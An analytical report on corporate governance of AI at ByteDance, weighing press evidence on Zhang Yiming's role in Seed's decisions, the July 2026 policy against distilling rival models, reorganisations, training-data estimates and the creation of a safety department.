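Even this advantage may be small at ByteDance, because the Party was already inside the company. When Wu joined the board, the editor in chief was Zhang Fuping, whom Sayari also identifies as the secretary of ByteDance's Party committee. The state's director therefore gained a veto over replacing an editor who already answered to the Party. A count of 138 members doesn't show what the committee does in practice, and Rithmire told The China Project that "we don't know how these Party cells influence firms' decisions".

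The CAC's main power over AI is regulatory. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules apply to Doubao whichever ByteDance company provides it, so the CAC can demand changes to the chatbot even if Beijing Douyin is not involved. The state's director has no comparable power over a model, and has at most a minority vote on the plans of the company that offers it.

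Export controls reach even further, because they can restrict what the parent does with technology abroad. China has forbidden the export of the algorithm behind TikTok's recommendations, as the U.S. government noted in its brief. That gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, even though it had no golden share in the company.

In October 2026 China proposed similar controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. If the final list includes technology in the Seed models, ByteDance would need permission to install those models in a foreign data centre, but it could still serve foreign customers from China. Technology ByteDance had already released as open source would be exempt.

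## Zhang Yiming's part in decisions about AI

Zhang has most of ByteDance's votes but no title, so other people formally make its decisions about AI. But press reports describe Zhang attending Seed's meetings, recruiting its leader and settling an argument about how it trains its models. Most of these reports rely on unnamed staff. ByteDance has confirmed one of the reported policies, but not that Zhang made it.

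### The formal line of decision

Wu Yonghui heads Seed, which has about 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Wu was a research vice president at Google DeepMind before joining ByteDance in early 2025. Zhang Chi, who worked at Seed for a year from 2025, called Wu "the official leader of the entire Seed" in Into Asia's podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*.

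It is less clear who Wu's boss is. 邓 and 张 report that Seed's head answers directly to "top management" (最高管理层), but don't name anyone. They presumably mean Liang, the chief executive.

Liang tells staff what the company's priorities are. In January 2026 they were the Doubao chatbot, its overseas counterpart Dola, and top-of-the-market pay for talent, as Sun reported in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (2026). Liang also explains reorganisations to staff. On 30 July an internal email announced that the product team of Feishu, ByteDance's office software, was moving into Doubao and its sales team into the cloud business, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？*. A week later Liang told staff the reasons were that AI for office work was developing faster than expected and that business customers now mattered more, 凤凰网科技 reported.

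Wu makes decisions inside Seed, including setting a target to release at least one world model that performs as well as Google's Genie 3 by the end of 2026. A world model generates a simulated environment that responds to what the user does in it. The target appears in 钛媒体's *罕见表态，张一鸣全面升级AI大战*, a commentary that draws on The Information and Chinese media.

Another decision was how large to make the next version of Seedance, ByteDance's video generator. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, who led its pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), wanted at least 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some colleagues preferred to try 100 billion first. Wu and Zhou Chang, another Seed leader, backed Zeng at a formal review, according to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*. Zhang does not appear in this account, which suggests that Seed can settle even an expensive technical question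 without him.

### Zhang's return to AI work

When Zhang announced his resignation as chief executive in May 2021, he told staff that he had been relying on old knowledge for years and had trouble following some technical discussions. He wanted to study and gave himself ten years to do it.

By early 2024 Zhang was taking an interest in ByteDance's generative AI. The South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* cites an unnamed source on how "people who hold major sway at the company", including Zhang, now saw the technology. The source did not describe a decision, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

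Zhang attended a monthly review with Seed's core technical team from the second half of 2024, according to 钛媒体's commentary on his return. It adds that he usually listened and asked questions at internal meetings and rarely offered an opinion. If this account is right, he knew Seed's work in detail well before the press reported him intervening in it.

IT之家 credits Zhang with recruiting Wu in 2025. This may be his most important contribution to ByteDance's AI, because Wu has run Seed since then. But the article doesn't explain whether Zhang picked Wu, persuaded a candidate someone else had found, or only approved the appointment, and it includes no confirmation from ByteDance.

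Also in early 2025, Seed set up Seed Edge, a group for long-term research. Its researchers have no quarterly goals or half-yearly performance reviews, and they have their own computing power. Zhang reportedly backed the group, according to Tech Edition (2025), which cites Chinese media reports that he was directly involved in shaping ByteDance's ambitions for artificial general intelligence (AGI). ByteDance had not commented further at the time. Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager, has since said the group exists to protect long-term work, but the published accounts of Zhu's remarks don't mention Zhang.

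### The July 2026 meeting on distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Zhang Chi, the former Seed researcher, gave the example of teaching a model mathematics. A company can pay an expert to write out a long solution, or it can ask Claude or Gemini the question and copy the answer into its training data, which is much cheaper and faster. In the interview, published in April 2026, he also said that "we sort of spent too much time on distillation", though it isn't clear whether he meant ByteDance or Chinese companies in general.

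According to 钛媒体, whenever a competitor released a stronger open model, Seed's staff argued about whether to rely on distilling other companies' frontier models. When the question came up again at a meeting of all Seed staff in July 2026, Zhang reportedly said that Seed should not rely on distillation, even if it fell behind for a time.

The Information first reported the story on 5 August, citing employees who had attended. The next day, Chinese outlets quoted Zhang, citing their own sources inside ByteDance. He had called for "long-termism and delayed gratification" instead of using other people's output to climb the rankings temporarily, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, which relays the Shanghai outlet The Paper. Almost the same words appear in a Beijing News story by 罗 (2026), *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*. The outlets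 probably shared a source, perhaps one that ByteDance was happy to see quoted, so the Chinese stories add less support than independent reports would.

The rule is narrower than some headlines implied. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) cautions that Zhang was speaking at a Seed meeting, and that the original report didn't describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. ByteDance could, for instance, still use one of its own large models to train a smaller, cheaper one, which is how companies mostly used distillation before ChatGPT.

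Seed seems to enforce the rule. According to 凤凰网科技, it monitors for unusual calls to other companies' models and filters data from open-source models more strictly, so that researchers can't secretly train on those models' outputs.

Liang backed the policy at a companywide meeting on 6 August, the day after The Information's story. According to people familiar with the meeting cited by Caixin Global (2026), Liang admitted that ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading overseas ones, but said the company would keep developing its own models and accept the lag.

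### Why ByteDance chose not to distil

Zhu, who works on post-training (the later stage in which a company refines a model's behaviour and skills), gave the fullest explanation in a speech at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026. Seed published the speech on its official account, so it is a company statement rather than a leak. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reproduces much of the text.

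Zhu conceded that distillation was the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within a few months, but gave two reasons against it:

1. The technique will stop working so well. Much of its value comes from copying the written reasoning that a stronger model produces on the way to an answer. Zhu expects future models to do more of this reasoning in internal numerical states that people can't read, leaving competitors with less to copy.
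2. Distillation hides what a team is doing wrong. If Seed adds a few trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality distilled data during post-training, the model improves quickly, but nobody can then tell whether the pre-training was any good. The team doesn't learn how to build a strong model itself, and has little to innovate from.

Zhu also admitted that the choice could leave ByteDance in a very weak position or do it serious harm if the company falls too far behind.

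Others suspected a political motive. *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026) linked the decision to accusations that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. According to 钛媒体, The Information attributed it partly to the risks TikTok faced in the United States. At the August meeting, Liang rejected the idea that ByteDance was acting because of outside pressure, calling it a guess. Liang told staff that the real reason was to have the team delay gratification and build a solid technical base, which mattered for reaching AGI.

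Zhu's second reason is specific enough to be convincing, and it explains why Seed also restricts distillation from open-source models, many of them Chinese. Fear of American scrutiny explains this less well, although an open model may itself have been trained on outputs copied from American models. Liang's denial is weaker evidence, since a company that feared such scrutiny would be unlikely to say so to all its staff. The Information had also called the TikTok risk only part of the reason. Both motives could have played a role, and ByteDance would have had good technical grounds for the policy even without the political motive.

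Zhu is also vague about who made the decision, saying that Seed discussed distillation internally and then "we" decided against it. ByteDance has therefore confirmed the policy and the reasons for it, but the evidence for Zhang's part in the decision still comes from unnamed employees.

### Zhang's time and the spatial video model

Around the time of the July meeting, Xu Xin, the founder of Capital Today, said on a podcast that Zhang spends half his time on Seed. Her firm owns ByteDance shares, so she may well have good information. But she was using Zhang as an example to persuade the head of a robotics company to do less management and follow the technology more closely, so "half" may be a loose figure. The Information also reported that Zhang gives Seed about half of his working time and energy, but neither figure shows what he does with that time.

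Zhang was "personally overseeing" a model that generates interactive 3D video in real time, according to unnamed people cited in a September Bloomberg report, *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (The Star, 2026). The model builds on Seedance and would create virtual worlds for users of ByteDance's Pico headsets. Zhang had been coordinating several business units and committing AI resources and computing capacity to the model.

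This is the clearest report of Zhang managing a particular project. Computing power is scarce at ByteDance, so assigning it to one model usually means taking it from another. Formally, an executive would still have to approve Zhang's choices.

The support for the story is thin, however. ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg, and TNW's *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* notes that it had not verified the account independently. TNW also cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that world models were already at the top of ByteDance's AI priorities for 2026. Zhang may have chosen that priority, or taken charge of a project Wu had already planned.

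Zhang is also rumoured to be leading work on a model with 10 trillion parameters. 钛媒体 repeats the rumour from unspecified foreign posts. The model itself is better documented. Three people told the Financial Times that pre-training was at an early stage, according to OODA Loop's summary, *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*, which doesn't mention Zhang.

### The autumn 2026 meeting

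Zhang spoke to the AI staff again in the autumn, at an all-hands meeting that Bloomberg reported on 11 November. He told them that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not match them until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. He also presented a plan to launch, within weeks, an AI assistant similar to Meta's Muse, which carries out tasks for its users.

The Paper published its own account a day later, *张一鸣谈字节AI* (范, 2026), attributed to several people with knowledge of the meeting. It gives the same dates and adds that ByteDance should measure its models against the best in the world. Neither account includes a confirmation from ByteDance.

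The dates are more a forecast than a target, since "at the earliest" doesn't commit anyone to meeting them. But a forecast from the founder can work like a policy. If Zhang doesn't expect Seed to catch up before 2029, its managers have less reason to fear for their jobs when a model ranks poorly in 2027, and less excuse for taking shortcuts. He also discussed distillation again at the same meeting, but in IT之家's summary he warned only against relying on it too much, which allows more use of it than the wording reported in July.

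The accounts differ on one point, the size of Seed's pre-training datasets. Zhang called training data one of the most urgent problems, and Bloomberg reported that he described the datasets as "orders of magnitude" smaller than those of Seed's leading American rivals. Two Chinese summaries keep that wording, one by IT之家 and the other 杨's *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (2026). The Paper's version says only that the datasets are "still smaller". 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026) also has the milder wording, but it took the story from The Paper.

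An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies a gap of at least a hundredfold. Zhu's speech offers a way to check this. Zhu cited an industry guess that the frontier labs pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic (written by AI models). Taking that figure as correct, the size of Seed's dataset would be:

| If Seed's data is smaller by a factor of | Seed's dataset |
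|---|---|
| 4 | 50 trillion tokens |
| 10 | 20 trillion tokens |
| 100 | 2 trillion tokens |
| 1,000 | 0.2 trillion tokens |

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. ByteDance, with far more money to spend on AI two years later, is very unlikely to use 2 trillion or fewer. Zhu said the frontier labs' data was several times that of Chinese companies, which is closer to the first row. The Paper's version therefore seems more accurate about the data. Zhang may still have used the stronger phrase, either loosely or about one kind of data, such as synthetic text.

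Seed is acting on the data shortage. Zhu said it is spending heavily on its own data pipeline and on buying data legally, and plans a much larger next model. This matches what Zhang told staff a few weeks earlier, but Seed's managers could just as easily have told him about the shortage as taken instructions from him.

### The 2026 reorganisations

In August 2026 Seed's foundation-model team created four departments: one for pre-training data, one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and two for post-training, covering work products and chat. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes the change without mentioning Zhang. The four department heads report to Wu, according to 钛媒体. Until then Seed had organised its teams by type of model, such as text, code or vision, and several had built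 their own data and post-training groups. ByteDance no longer had enough computing power for so many parallel efforts.

Zhou Chang lost his original team, which worked on models that interpret images, because of the change. Zhou later left, and Zeng Yan took over more and more of his work. 钛媒体 argues that Zeng rose because her belief in very large models fits Zhang's thinking. This is the columnist's inference, and the article offers no evidence that Zhang chose between the two. Seedance's success under Zeng is a simpler explanation.

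### Direction or details

The evidence that Zhang sets Seed's general direction is fairly good. Employees described his stand on distillation, and Liang and Zhu later defended the same policy.

Staff were still arguing about the question in July, which suggests that it was open or that nobody below Zhang had been able to settle it. Liang and Wu may have already made the decision, with Zhang only lending it his authority, but that seems less likely.

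The evidence that Zhang makes specific decisions is much weaker. The main examples are the spatial video model and Wu's recruitment, and both rest on unsourced or anonymous claims. In the one technical dispute with a detailed public account, over the size of Seedance, Wu and Zhou Chang supported the winning side.

Press coverage probably exaggerates Zhang's part in decisions about AI. A remark by the founder, one of China's richest people, makes headlines, while Wu's decisions about data or model design rarely become public. But Zhang's votes give managers a reason to treat even a stated preference as an instruction.

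### Who decides about safety

In October 2026 Seed became the first major Chinese AI lab to set up a separate safety and alignment department, according to IT之家. The department recruited about ten core researchers, around 1% of Seed's staff. IT之家 doesn't attribute the decision to create it to Zhang or anyone else. Because the department is part of Seed, its head would normally report to Wu, directly or through another manager.

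The published accounts of the July and autumn meetings include no remarks by Zhang on safety, alignment or the conditions for releasing a model. This is weak evidence about his views, since the leaks cover only a few sentences from long meetings and reporters were most interested in the race with American labs. 邓 and 张's summary of Zhu's speech doesn't mention safety either.

Some of what Zhang did tell staff could affect safety indirectly. His acceptance of a temporary lag reduces the pressure to rush out a model, although his reported reason was to build better models, not safer ones. The planned assistant could increase the risk, because ByteDance meant to launch it within weeks and an AI that acts for its users can do more damage than one that only answers questions. None of the reports identifies who would approve that launch, or who could stop it if the new safety department objected.
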